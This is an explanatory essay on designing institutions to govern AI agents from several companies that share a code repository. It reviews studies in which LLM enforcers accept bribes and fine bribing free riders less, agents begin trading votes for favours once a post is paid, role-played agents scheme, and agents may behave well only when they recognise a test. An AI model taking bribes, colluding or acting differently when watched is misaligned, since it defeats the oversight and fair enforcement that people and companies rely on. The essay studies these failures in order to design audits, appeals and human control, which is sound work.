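Suppose the companies choose C1 to audit reviews. Every week C1 reads a sample and reports the careless ones, and software takes the published number of hours from the company responsible. As an enforcer, C1 can fail in several ways. It may be lenient with company C's agents. It may overlook B2's careless reviews because B2 promises to approve company C's next change. It may also make an honest mistake, such as reporting A3 for a short review when the change needed only a short one.

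Checking C1's audits takes computing hours, and each company would rather leave the job to another. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this problem a second-order dilemma when the job is punishment. The agents could punish anyone who fails to punish, and *In Search of Machine Normativity* reports that language-model agents can develop such a norm. But when researchers told agents to be very bold and vengeful, almost all the agents cheated in two of ten runs, and agents that punished cheating were punished themselves.

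### Why checking lapses

Lee, Iwasa and colleagues (2019), in *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption*, use a mathematical model to show why people stop watching their enforcers. Two players can each pay 0.5 to give the other a benefit of 1. Each also pays a fee of 0.2 to an umpire. An honest umpire fines a cheat 2, while a corrupt one accepts a bribe of 0.2 instead. Before playing, a player can pay 0.1 to learn which kind of umpire it has, and can refuse to play. Players and umpires tend to copy whoever earns more, which produces a cycle:

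1. While nearly all umpires are honest, checking them is a waste, so cooperative players stop.
2. Corrupt umpires now lose no clients and collect bribes, so they spread.
3. Cheating pays and cooperation collapses, except among players who check and avoid corrupt umpires.
4. Honest umpires now attract more business and return, and checking begins to look wasteful again.

Honest umpires can return only if checking costs less than √(*f*(*f* + *B*)), where *f* is the fee and *B* the bribe. Here that limit is about 0.28. In one simulation, umpires were honest a little more than two-thirds of the time. With larger populations and more random experimenting, the swings in corruption died down and left it at a steady level.

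The repository can break this cycle by making checks compulsory and taking the time for them from the shared 900 hours, so that no company decides each week whether to check. Software can confirm with almost no effort that a fine matches the published schedule. Deciding whether a review was careless still takes judgement, which leaves C1 room to sell favours.

### The bribery game

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney tested whether language models in charge of fines can be bribed. They ran 4,320 games, each with five players and 15 rounds. All the players in a game ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

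Each player received 10 points per round and could contribute some of them to a shared pool, as in the public-goods game. One player was the leader throughout. The leader saw everyone's contributions and could fine the other players. The limit on total fines was three times higher in half the games. Fined points disappeared, so leaders earned nothing by fining.

Baltaji and Varshney compared three versions. In the first, nobody could pay anyone. In the second, members could offer points to the leader or each other, with a short note. The third added a scripted member that never contributed and offered the leader one point every round. A leader accepted or rejected each offer and then set the fines separately, so a payment guaranteed nothing. A player's payoff for the round was

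10 − *c* + ρ*C* − payments made + payments received − fine,

where *c* is the player's contribution, *C* is the total in the pool, and ρ is what each point in the pool returns to every player (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7). Payments cancel out when all five payoffs are added together. A bribe therefore harms the group only by changing contributions or fines.

All players had instructions to maximise their own earnings. Some leaders had no other instruction, some were also responsible for the group's earnings, and some had to put the group first if the two conflicted.

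Luna leaders were much easier on free riders who offered payment. When payments were secret, leaders who cared only about their own earnings fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if they didn't pay and 1.8 if they did. The average fines were 2.1 and 0.4 under leaders responsible for the group, and 2.3 and 0.7 under leaders told to put the group first.

A bribe can easily reverse the incentive to contribute. If ρ is 0.5, a member who keeps all 10 points gains 5, and a fine of 7.7 turns this into a loss of 2.7. But if the member gives the leader one point and the fine drops to 1.8, free-riding gains 2.2. Free riders who bribed the leader and escaped a fine usually did the same in the next round. When a leader rejected a bribe, the member contributed 1.2 to 2.9 points more in the next round, so refusing bribes seems to have helped.

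Haiku members hardly ever offered bribes, but Haiku leaders still punished badly. When payments became possible, self-interested leaders raised their fines by 26%, members contributed 16% less, and the group's earnings fell by 11.5%. Even when payments were impossible, members contributed only 2.1 points under Haiku leaders told to put the group first, compared with 6.2 under self-interested ones. Instructing a leader to serve the group therefore doesn't remove the need to test how it behaves.

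### When disclosure helps and when it backfires

In half the games, all players could see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines. The table shows average group earnings per round. A group earns 50 points if nobody contributes and nobody pays a fine.

| Model and leader's instruction | No payments, no disclosure | Payments, secret | Payments, disclosed | Scripted briber, secret | Scripted briber, disclosed |
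|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings | 92.5 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| Luna, also group earnings | 84.8 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| Luna, group first | 97.2 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Haiku, own earnings | 83.3 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Haiku, also group earnings | 75.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| Haiku, group first | 65.6 | 63.2 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

Without the scripted briber, disclosure lowered earnings by 7.3% under self-interested Luna leaders and raised them by 9.1% under Haiku leaders who put the group first. The other four differences were too small to be statistically clear. With the briber, disclosure lowered earnings in all six rows, by 3.5% to 15.2%, and only the 3.5% drop was not statistically clear.

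A group earns less when one member stops contributing. Baltaji and Varshney calculated this expected loss and found that Luna groups lost a further 2 to 9 percentage points when the history was secret, and 11 to 17 when it was public. The loss was probably larger with a public history because everyone could see a free rider pay one point and escape punishment. Under self-interested Luna leaders, members' contributions halved. Haiku members didn't copy the bribes, but under some leaders they contributed less once they could see a persistent free rider.

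Disclosure can also fail among people. Michael Muthukrishna, whose team designed the original bribery game, tested it on 194 people, according to LSE. Nautilus reports that transparency raised contributions when leaders had strong powers or the pool paid well. When leaders were weak and returns were poor, full transparency had no effect and partial transparency made things worse.

None of this is a good argument for secrecy, because the players in the AI experiment couldn't respond to what they learned by appealing, replacing the leader or cancelling a fine. The repository should therefore send C1's decisions first to somebody who can reverse them, and tell the other agents about a bribe and its punishment at the same time. Nobody has tested this kind of selective disclosure yet.

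### Elected leaders

An election gives members some power over their leader. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) let groups of agents harvest a shared, regrowing resource for up to six rounds. Each candidate had a set character, from altruistic to fiercely competitive. The candidates published plans each round, and the voters elected a leader by plurality. The leader couldn't fine anyone, but it guided the discussion and reported on harvests that only it could see.

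Across three models, groups with elected leaders earned 55.4% more than groups without leaders and lasted 128.6% longer. They also earned 16.7% more than groups with a permanent leader. However, the comparison with leaderless groups isn't quite fair, because the groups with elections also contained agents told to care about others, and those agents harvested little.

Elections protected groups against a bad leader, but did worse than the best permanent leader. In groups of eight honest GPT-4o agents, elected leaders achieved a total of 179, compared with 221 for a permanent leader who aimed to maximise the group's reward. A permanent competitive leader achieved only 101, and the resource usually ran out after one round. Elections gave less protection when agents were free to deceive. With mostly selfish candidates, GPT-4o groups then lasted 1.8 rounds instead of 3.9.

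In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin and colleagues added institutions one at a time to a public-goods game with five agents: public and private messages, a manager who could punish and reward, a salary for the manager, and elections every five rounds. Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16% of decisions with no institutions in place and in all decisions under a manager.

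One drawback of paying the manager was that it encouraged private deals, such as votes in return for favours. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents had never offered such deals but began to once the job carried a salary. Qwen agents more than doubled their offers, and GPT-4o agents never made any. Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups running on a single model kept theirs in all 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 44 of 48, partly because challengers split the opposing vote.

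These results and the bribery game both show that private gain changes how some models use or seek power, though others resist it. They also show that good behaviour under one set of rules is a poor guide to behaviour under another, so the companies should test C1 with bribes on offer before they appoint it.

The findings on transparency seem to conflict. When Seyedin and colleagues made punishments public, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok agents broke none of their promises about contributions, compared with 2% to 4% when the source of a punishment was hidden. Qwen agents broke about 21% either way. These agents saw the manager's reasons for each punishment but never saw one another's contributions. In the bribery game, agents saw who had cheated and paid, with no explanation. Publishing a justified punishment probably has a different effect from publishing evidence that cheating works. The differences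 in promise-breaking are also small, and each setup was run only five times.

### Dividing the enforcer's powers

One remedy is to have different parties make the rules, detect breaches and judge cases. In the repository, the companies could write the review rules, C1 could look for breaches, and an outside agent could decide each case.

The objection is that a briber may then need to bribe only one of them. Suppose an auditor and a judge each have a one-in-five chance of accepting a bribe, independently of one another. Company B can get an innocent rival fined only if both accept, which has a 4% chance. But B can escape its own fine if either accepts, which has a 36% chance, compared with 20% for a single enforcer. The companies can reduce this risk by appointing two auditors, either of whom can open a case, and a second judge for appeals. B must then bribe both auditors or both judges to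 escape, which has about an 8% chance. If the enforcers all run on one model and accept the same bribes, most of this protection disappears.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a larger version for agents with many owners. Agents make the working rules, software carries them out, and people judge disputes and hold owners responsible. Agents can set budgets and deadlines, but only people can change the standards the system uses to evaluate agents. If the human judges don't respond to a warning, software freezes the suspicious work.

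This design's own enforcers also need oversight. They are built-in, unelected clerk agents that register members, run debates, inspect the process and turn decisions into code. A clerk that mistranslates a decision could change the law without a vote. Ruan and Zhang limit what each clerk may do and record its actions, but leave elections for clerks to later work. The repository could have agents from two companies check every translated rule against the original decision.

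An enforcer also shouldn't control the resource it protects. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw money from a pool that regrew each round. With equal agents, the pool survived all 12 rounds in 27 of 30 runs across six models. It survived in 14 when one agent, the boss, chose last but had the same withdrawal limit as the others, and in seven when that agent, now a king, could also take everything left. With GPT-5, the pool survived every run under a boss and none under a king. The bosses and kings had no duty to enforce anything, but the results are a good reason to cap C1's powers and keep fined hours away from company C.

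### Changing who enforces

Rotation makes it harder for a briber and an enforcer to build a relationship. The German federal government rotates staff for this reason. *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink) found, in an experiment with people, that pairing officials and bribers at random in every round reduced both bribes and the bad decisions they caused. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often to strangers. In the experiment in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), firms offered bribes just as often under rotation, but officials accepted fewer.

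Replacing one agent with another may achieve much less. If A1 replaces B1 and runs on the same model, a bribe that worked on B1 may well work on A1. Agents that share a memory can also carry a deal from one term to the next. The repository therefore needs to rotate models and operators as well as agents. It also needs to draw the enforcer at random after the breach, so that nobody knows in advance whom to bribe.

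Rotating enforcers also loses the experience they have built up, though this may matter less for agents, which can read the complete case file. When Seyedin and colleagues changed the manager every round, groups of Claude agents earned as much as under a permanent manager, Qwen groups earned 8% less, and GPT-4o groups earned 9% more.

An enforcer from a fourth company would have no product that competes with the library's users. Qwen agents contributed in 91% to 95% of decisions under a manager running on another model, compared with 56% to 76% under a Qwen manager. This is only weak evidence for using outsiders, because each pairing had only two runs and the outside managers never punished anyone. An outsider may also misunderstand the code or want to keep its biggest customer happy. The companies can test its judgement on old cases with known answers, and each pay it the same amount in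 advance, whatever it decides.

### Reasons, appeals and recall

The recorded reasons that Törnberg recommends aren't enough on their own, because a language model can easily write convincing reasons for a decision it made on other grounds. The record should also contain the rule, the evidence and the exact information C1 received. The companies can then rerun the case with their names swapped, as in the test for traded approvals.

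An appeal lets a company challenge a single decision without removing the enforcer. The appeal should go to a different model run by a different operator, to avoid repeating the first judge's bias, and that model shouldn't see the first verdict until it has reached its own. Because agents can file appeals with almost no effort, a deposit of two hours, returned if the appeal succeeds or raises a reasonable doubt, would discourage company B from appealing everything. The fine can wait until the appeal is decided, but a block on a dangerous merge should stay in place meanwhile.

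Recall removes an enforcer who keeps getting cases wrong. Its main weakness is that offenders can use it too. If C1 discovers that companies A and B are trading approvals, the two companies can dismiss it with their two votes out of three. A fixed term of, say, eight weeks would protect C1, with earlier removal only if an outside judge finds bias, bribery or repeated errors. Ordinary renewal can be a yes-or-no vote, so that challengers can't split the opposition as they did in the elections. C1's unfinished cases should pass to its successor, or a company could escape a fine by getting rid of the auditor.

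### What people must keep

All these enforcers can still serve the wrong purpose very efficiently. Törnberg notes that experiments can test whether agents follow stated objectives but can't determine whether those objectives are legitimate. His principle of human direction leaves that question to people, who must themselves answer to those affected. In the repository, people should keep four powers:

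- **The aims.** People at the three companies decide what the library is for and whose needs come first.
- **The acceptable risks.** They decide, for instance, how many faulty changes they would tolerate in a year, and the designer sets the approval threshold to match.
- **The last appeal.** A person makes the final decision in a serious dispute. An outside arbitrator is best, since a manager at company A may have wanted the breach.
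- **The power to stop the system.** People hold keys that can halt merging and withdraw every agent's access, and no agent can change or block those keys.

The usual objection to human review is that people are too slow. Suppose the nine agents take 5,000 actions a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take more than 800 hours, the work of about twenty full-time employees. The agents would have to wait, and tired reviewers would soon approve actions without checking them.

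People can govern the rules without approving each action. Reviewing five appeals and a random sample of twenty decisions each week takes about eight hours, at twenty minutes each. When reviewers find a problem, they change the rule, and software applies the change to the next 5,000 actions. An automatic freeze like the one in AgentCity can hold a suspicious action until someone is available to review it.

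This works only for mistakes that people can still undo when they find them. They can reverse a bad merge on Monday morning, but they can't recall customer data that an agent published on Saturday night. Irreversible actions like this are rare enough for a person to approve each one beforehand. The power to stop the system also needs a limit, because company C could use it to delay a rival's release. Any one company might be allowed to halt merging for a day, but a second company or the arbitrator would have to agree to extend the halt.

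## Testing and revising the institution

After two months, the repository might have had no faulty merges, few fines and a release every week. Good rules could explain this, but so could a run of easy changes, or a better model that company B adopted in the third week. To find out, somebody has to run the same agents on the same work under different rules.

### Changing one rule and nothing else

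Agents can restart from the same point, which makes such a comparison practical. Törnberg proposes experiments with populations of agents that have the same models, tasks and resources and differ only in their rules. In the repository, the nine agents could review 200 old changes under the present rules, then return to their starting memories and review the same changes with one rule altered.

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, used this method to study rules about who bears the loss when a group fails. Three agents held different amounts of a resource and had up to three rounds to put enough of it into a common fund. If the fund was short after a round, the rule in force could remove one agent. If it was short at the end, all the remaining agents lost their places. Chen compared five rules in 228 combinations of resources and targets, changing only the passage that stated the rule.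 The study covered seven models and 33,924 games. The table shows the average share of agents removed for three of the models.

| Who goes after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| An agent drawn at random | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| An agent the group votes out | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 46% |
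| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Removing the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the companies can't assume that a rule that worked well for somebody else's agents will work well for their own.

A one-round test can also make vague wording look much safer than it is over several rounds. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent lost its place 81% of the time when the rule specified that the poorest would be removed, and 22% of the time when the text omitted this, although the payoffs were identical. In three-round games with the same omission, the figure was 65%, because many agents worked out the hidden rule from the first removal.

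### Testing several rules together

Rules can also affect one another. Suppose the companies are considering private first ballots and more frequent audits, and they measure how many faulty changes get through per 100 reviewed:

| | Open ballots | Private first ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Few audits | 10 | 7 |
| Frequent audits | 8 | 9 |

If the companies test each reform alone, both seem to help, so they adopt both and end up with 9. A factorial design avoids this mistake by running every combination. With 100 episodes (single runs of a task) in each of the four cells, the companies can compare 200 episodes with private ballots against 200 without, and use the same 400 to judge the audits. Detecting an interaction, here a difference between the effects of private ballots with and without frequent audits, takes about four times as many episodes as detecting an average effect of the same size.

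Abdullah X plans a factorial follow-up to the POLIS study that would separately vary what agents know about the rule, which record the guard consults, and whether agents know how the guard works.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that researchers should evaluate a society of agents as a governed system and test the "model-in-institution", because agents that each behave well can still do harm together. The tests would use repeated dilemmas and vary the model family, the task, the structure of the shared resource, the mix of agents, the method of enforcement and the ways to repair damage.

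The paper also lists failures that a designer could measure, including overuse, free-riding, resource-intensive enforcement, cascades of punishment and failed repair. The repository could record how many hours enforcement takes, how often one fine leads to another, and how long a faulty merge stays in the code. The paper doesn't treat cooperation as the only goal, and more of it isn't always better. If Companies A and B approve each other's changes without reading them, they are cooperating, but they may merge faulty code.

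The programme would be expensive, because three settings for each of the six factors already give 729 combinations. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that measuring outcomes for whole groups quickly becomes complex and costly, so researchers have to choose measurements that are feasible.

### Scoring results and adherence separately

Törnberg distinguishes collective capability (what the agents accomplish) from collective alignment (whether they keep to the aims and limits people set). Tests of capability can use problems with known answers or work that contains planted errors. Tests of alignment have to give agents a chance to exceed their mandate, for example by offering B2 a quick fix that requires company C's private data.

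A score that combines useful merges and breaches can hide the trade-off between them. Suppose one set of rules produces 28 useful merges and two breaches in a week, while another produces 24 useful merges and no breaches. Which set scores higher depends on the weight given to a breach. If a breach counts as much as one lost merge, the first set wins by 26 to 24. If it counts as much as three, the second wins by 24 to 22. The companies would do better to agree on the highest breach rate they can accept, and then choose the most productive rules that stay below it.

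### What a clean record allows

No test can show that the breach rate is zero. If each episode has an independent chance *p* of a breach, the probability of a clean record over *n* episodes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence makes this probability 5%. For the 384 clean episodes in POLIS,

(1 − *p*)³⁸⁴ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0078, or about 0.8%.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean episodes, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer. The limit of about 1% given earlier for the same record comes from a different formula. At thirty changes a week, a rate of 0.8% would mean about twelve breaches a year.

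Stricter claims need far more episodes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, while the largest set of test prompts it reviewed had 2,100. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test of 384 episodes still has a 68% chance of a clean record.

The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. The 384 episodes came from 96 scenarios, each run with four models. If the four runs of a scenario always had the same result, there would be only 96 independent trials, and the limit would rise to about 3%. The correct limit is probably between the original figure and 3%, because the models behaved quite differently under some other rules.

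Two tests that found no breaches may not have measured the same thing. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares tests from several AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result was a count of tasks, with up to thirty attempts at each. The companies should therefore publish what counted as a breach, how they chose the cases and how many they ran.

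### How many episodes a comparison needs

Comparing two sets of rules often takes more episodes than people expect. For two breach rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed under each set of rules is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. To tell a rate of 12% from one of 7%, about the rates in POLIS with no rule and with a short written one, a tester needs

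*n* = 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.0651) / 0.0025 ≈ 535 episodes per arm.

With 384 changes per arm, the chance of detecting the difference falls to about two-thirds. Distinguishing 12% from 10% takes about 3,800 changes per arm. The repository receives about 1,560 changes a year, so detecting small improvements from live work would take too long.

Matching episodes can reduce the number needed. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), groups of five agents shared a simulated fishery for up to twelve rounds. In some runs, the agents could write laws as short programs, test them on a copy of the fishery and vote on whether to enact them. Rehm ran 40 matched pairs of runs, one with laws and one without, using the same model and the same random starting conditions for both. When fish were plentiful, 75% of the groups with laws lasted all twelve rounds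 without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of those without.

In 25 of the 40 pairs, both halves had the same outcome. In the other 15, the half with laws did better in 12 and worse in three. If laws made no difference, each of these 15 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the figure to 21%. The benefit may well be real, but 40 pairs are too few to establish it. When the fishery couldn't feed everyone, laws made no clear difference.

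A company that tries twenty rule changes and reports the best one will usually find an impressive result by luck. Before the test begins, it should write down its main measure and how many episodes it will run.

### A parliament of written characters

In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) tested political institutions on a society of 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. The legislators, citizens and media ran on DeepSeek-R1, and the mediator on GPT-4o. Each simulation lasted ten legislative sessions and included a 40% budget shortfall and a water shortage with rumours of corruption.

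The design had three dimensions with two settings each, which makes eight combinations:

- Elections used either first-past-the-post or proportional representation.
- The constitution was either a minimal charter with weak enforcement or a set of principles in the agents' instructions, such as putting public welfare first and including minorities.
- Debate was either free or led by the mediator, which looked for compromises.

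The main measure was the Power-Preservation Index. For this index, software scanned speeches, bills and media reports for language in eight categories, such as calls to ban the opposition from a debate, and weighted each instance by severity. Srinivasan and Patapati also measured policy stability, welfare and polarisation. They published figures for three combinations, all with first-past-the-post elections.

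| Measure | Minimal charter, free debate | Principles, free debate | Principles, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index (lower is better) | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Change in citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Polarisation (lower is better) | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The differences are large, but I read them more as evidence of what the agents said than of how they used power. An agent instructed to put public welfare first will probably talk less about crushing its opponents, whatever it does. Rehm also notes that the elections had no executable consequences. The table has no figures for the mediator under the minimal charter or for proportional representation, so it can't show whether the mediator would work alone or whether the electoral system matters. Srinivasan and Patapati warn that they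 ran few repetitions and that the index is only a proxy.

Another difficulty is that Srinivasan and Patapati gave the agents characters with traumas, fears and hidden agendas, including the belief that power is the only currency that matters. If an agent schemes under such instructions, we learn that the model can play a schemer, but little about how often an ordinary reviewing agent would scheme.

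Written characters are still useful for stress tests. The companies could tell a test agent to get company A's features merged by any means, and see which rules stop it. If the agent gets a change through without a valid decision, the companies have found a flaw in the rules to fix. If it fails, a cleverer agent may still succeed.

### Watching what no rule describes

A test of formal rules can miss practices that agents develop on their own, such as those that roughly 1,200 agents at OpenAI developed in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* acknowledges that the models' actions went against the goals of their assigned tasks.

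Informal practices needn't involve bad intentions. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which groups of agents formed shared conventions and strong collective biases, though the agents had no such bias individually. Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers can't reliably predict a group's behaviour from tests of its members, and have to check whether rules work in the society as a whole.

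In the repository, C1 might start reviewing whatever B2 proposes, or all nine agents might start treating "minor" in a title as a reason to skip the tests. Neither habit breaks a rule about approvals. To find such habits, the companies could check who reviews whom, how long reviews take and which phrases precede a quick approval. A tester could then delete the agents' notes and rerun a week's work. If the habit disappears, the agents were passing it on through their notes. If it returns, the model or the rules probably encourage it. Some habits deserve to become rules. For instance, if agents have begun to warn one another before editing the same file, the companies may want to require these warnings.

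MoltJournal, the journal for research agents that Törnberg founded, is an unusually easy institution to observe. Agents submit and review papers through a software interface. The journal's constitution is a numbered document that programs can read, and a public log records activities and decisions. Each contribution includes a record of the model behind it, but a lasting operator remains responsible for it. Operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions, and spend them on submissions.

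An outsider could use such a log to look for pairs of operators that keep accepting each other's papers, or for shallow reviews written to collect credits. To test a change to the constitution, the journal could assign papers at random to the old rule or the new one. Comparing the months before and after the change would give weaker evidence, because different agents may have joined in the meantime.

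Törnberg designed and runs the not-for-profit journal, and declares this as a competing interest. His article describes the journal's rules but gives no results, so MoltJournal is so far an example of how to build such an institution, without evidence that its rules work. A public log also has limits. Lee and colleagues point out that public posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, don't show how much an agent acted on its own and how much its user directed it. The repository's companies could partly address this by letting an auditor inspect their agents' instructions.

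### When agents recognise a test

An agent may behave well because it has noticed the test. This is probably the most serious objection to everything above, since a larger sample doesn't help. Suppose agents recognise half of the 384 episodes as tests and always obey the rules in those. Then only the other 192 episodes are evidence of normal behaviour, and the limit on the breach rate doubles to about 1.6%. If they recognise every episode, a clean record is no evidence of how they behave in live work.

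Small differences between a test and actual use can change how an agent behaves, even if it has no wish to deceive. In Rehm's study, agents under severe scarcity voted for their own removal 91% of the time when the ballot included a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when it included one about self-interest. A test prompt that stresses responsibility more than the daily instructions do could therefore produce a very misleading result.

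The companies can make tests harder to recognise by using real past changes, keeping the normal instructions and mixing planted faults into the ordinary queue. They can also compare test results with live audits. If B2 catches 95% of planted faults in an announced test but only 70% of those hidden in its daily work, the companies should use the 70% figure. A guard also helps because it blocks a forbidden merge whether or not the agent suspects a test. These measures can't rule out an agent that waits for a rare opportunity, so irreversible actions should still need a person's approval, however good the test results are.

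### Changing a rule safely

Suppose the companies want changes of fewer than ten lines to merge after one review by another company, without a full panel. A cautious procedure would have six steps:

1. Somebody drafts the amendment as a new numbered version of the rules. The draft states its purpose, the measure that should improve and the result that would count as failure.
2. Software applies the draft to the last 300 small changes and lists the faulty ones that would have got through. Agents then rework some of these cases under the new rule, because old votes can't show how agents adapt. A1 might split a forty-line change into five small ones.
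3. Named people decide. Agents may propose and criticise amendments, but each company appoints one person who can sign them. Two signatures are enough for a working rule like this one, while a change to who votes, or to the amendment procedure itself, needs all three.
4. The rule starts on a random half of small changes for four weeks, and lapses after eight unless the signatories renew it.
5. Any signatory can restore the previous version immediately, but nobody can introduce a new one this way. The companies then review what merged during the trial, since restoring a rule doesn't remove faulty code. Agents that followed the trial rule have committed no breach.
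6. The companies rerun a standard set of cases whenever any of them changes a model.

The live trial in step 4 can catch only gross failures. If the repository sees twelve small changes a week, about 24 of the 48 changes in four weeks fall under the new rule. Even if none of those 24 failed, a failure rate of about 12% would still be plausible. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from step 2, with monitoring afterwards.

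Rehm's experiments suggest taking particular care over what voters see in step 2. Rehm put different forms of one law, which removed an agent from the group, to a vote. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal was delayed, so that the preview showed nobody leaving. Showing voters the full source code didn't eliminate the difference, even though most of them described the removal in their own words.

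An amendment that suspends any agent after three careless reviews could pass easily if no agent has three yet. The preview should therefore show whom the rule would have affected over the past six months, as well as whom it would affect today.

The retest in step 6 matters because an institution that works with one model can fail with another. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society that went from stable government to total collapse when only the model changed. Chen would repeat the tests after any change to the resources, model, prompt or rules.

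A retest also needs a standard for "no worse". With fifty cases, a tester may find no clear difference because the sample is too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two safeguards that the companies could adopt. Testers decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, and they compare two samples from the same unchanged model. If they find a change between those samples, the test is faulty.

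Retesting can be cheap. The model responses for all 5,280 POLIS episodes cost about $3, although testing agents that work on real code for hours would cost much more.
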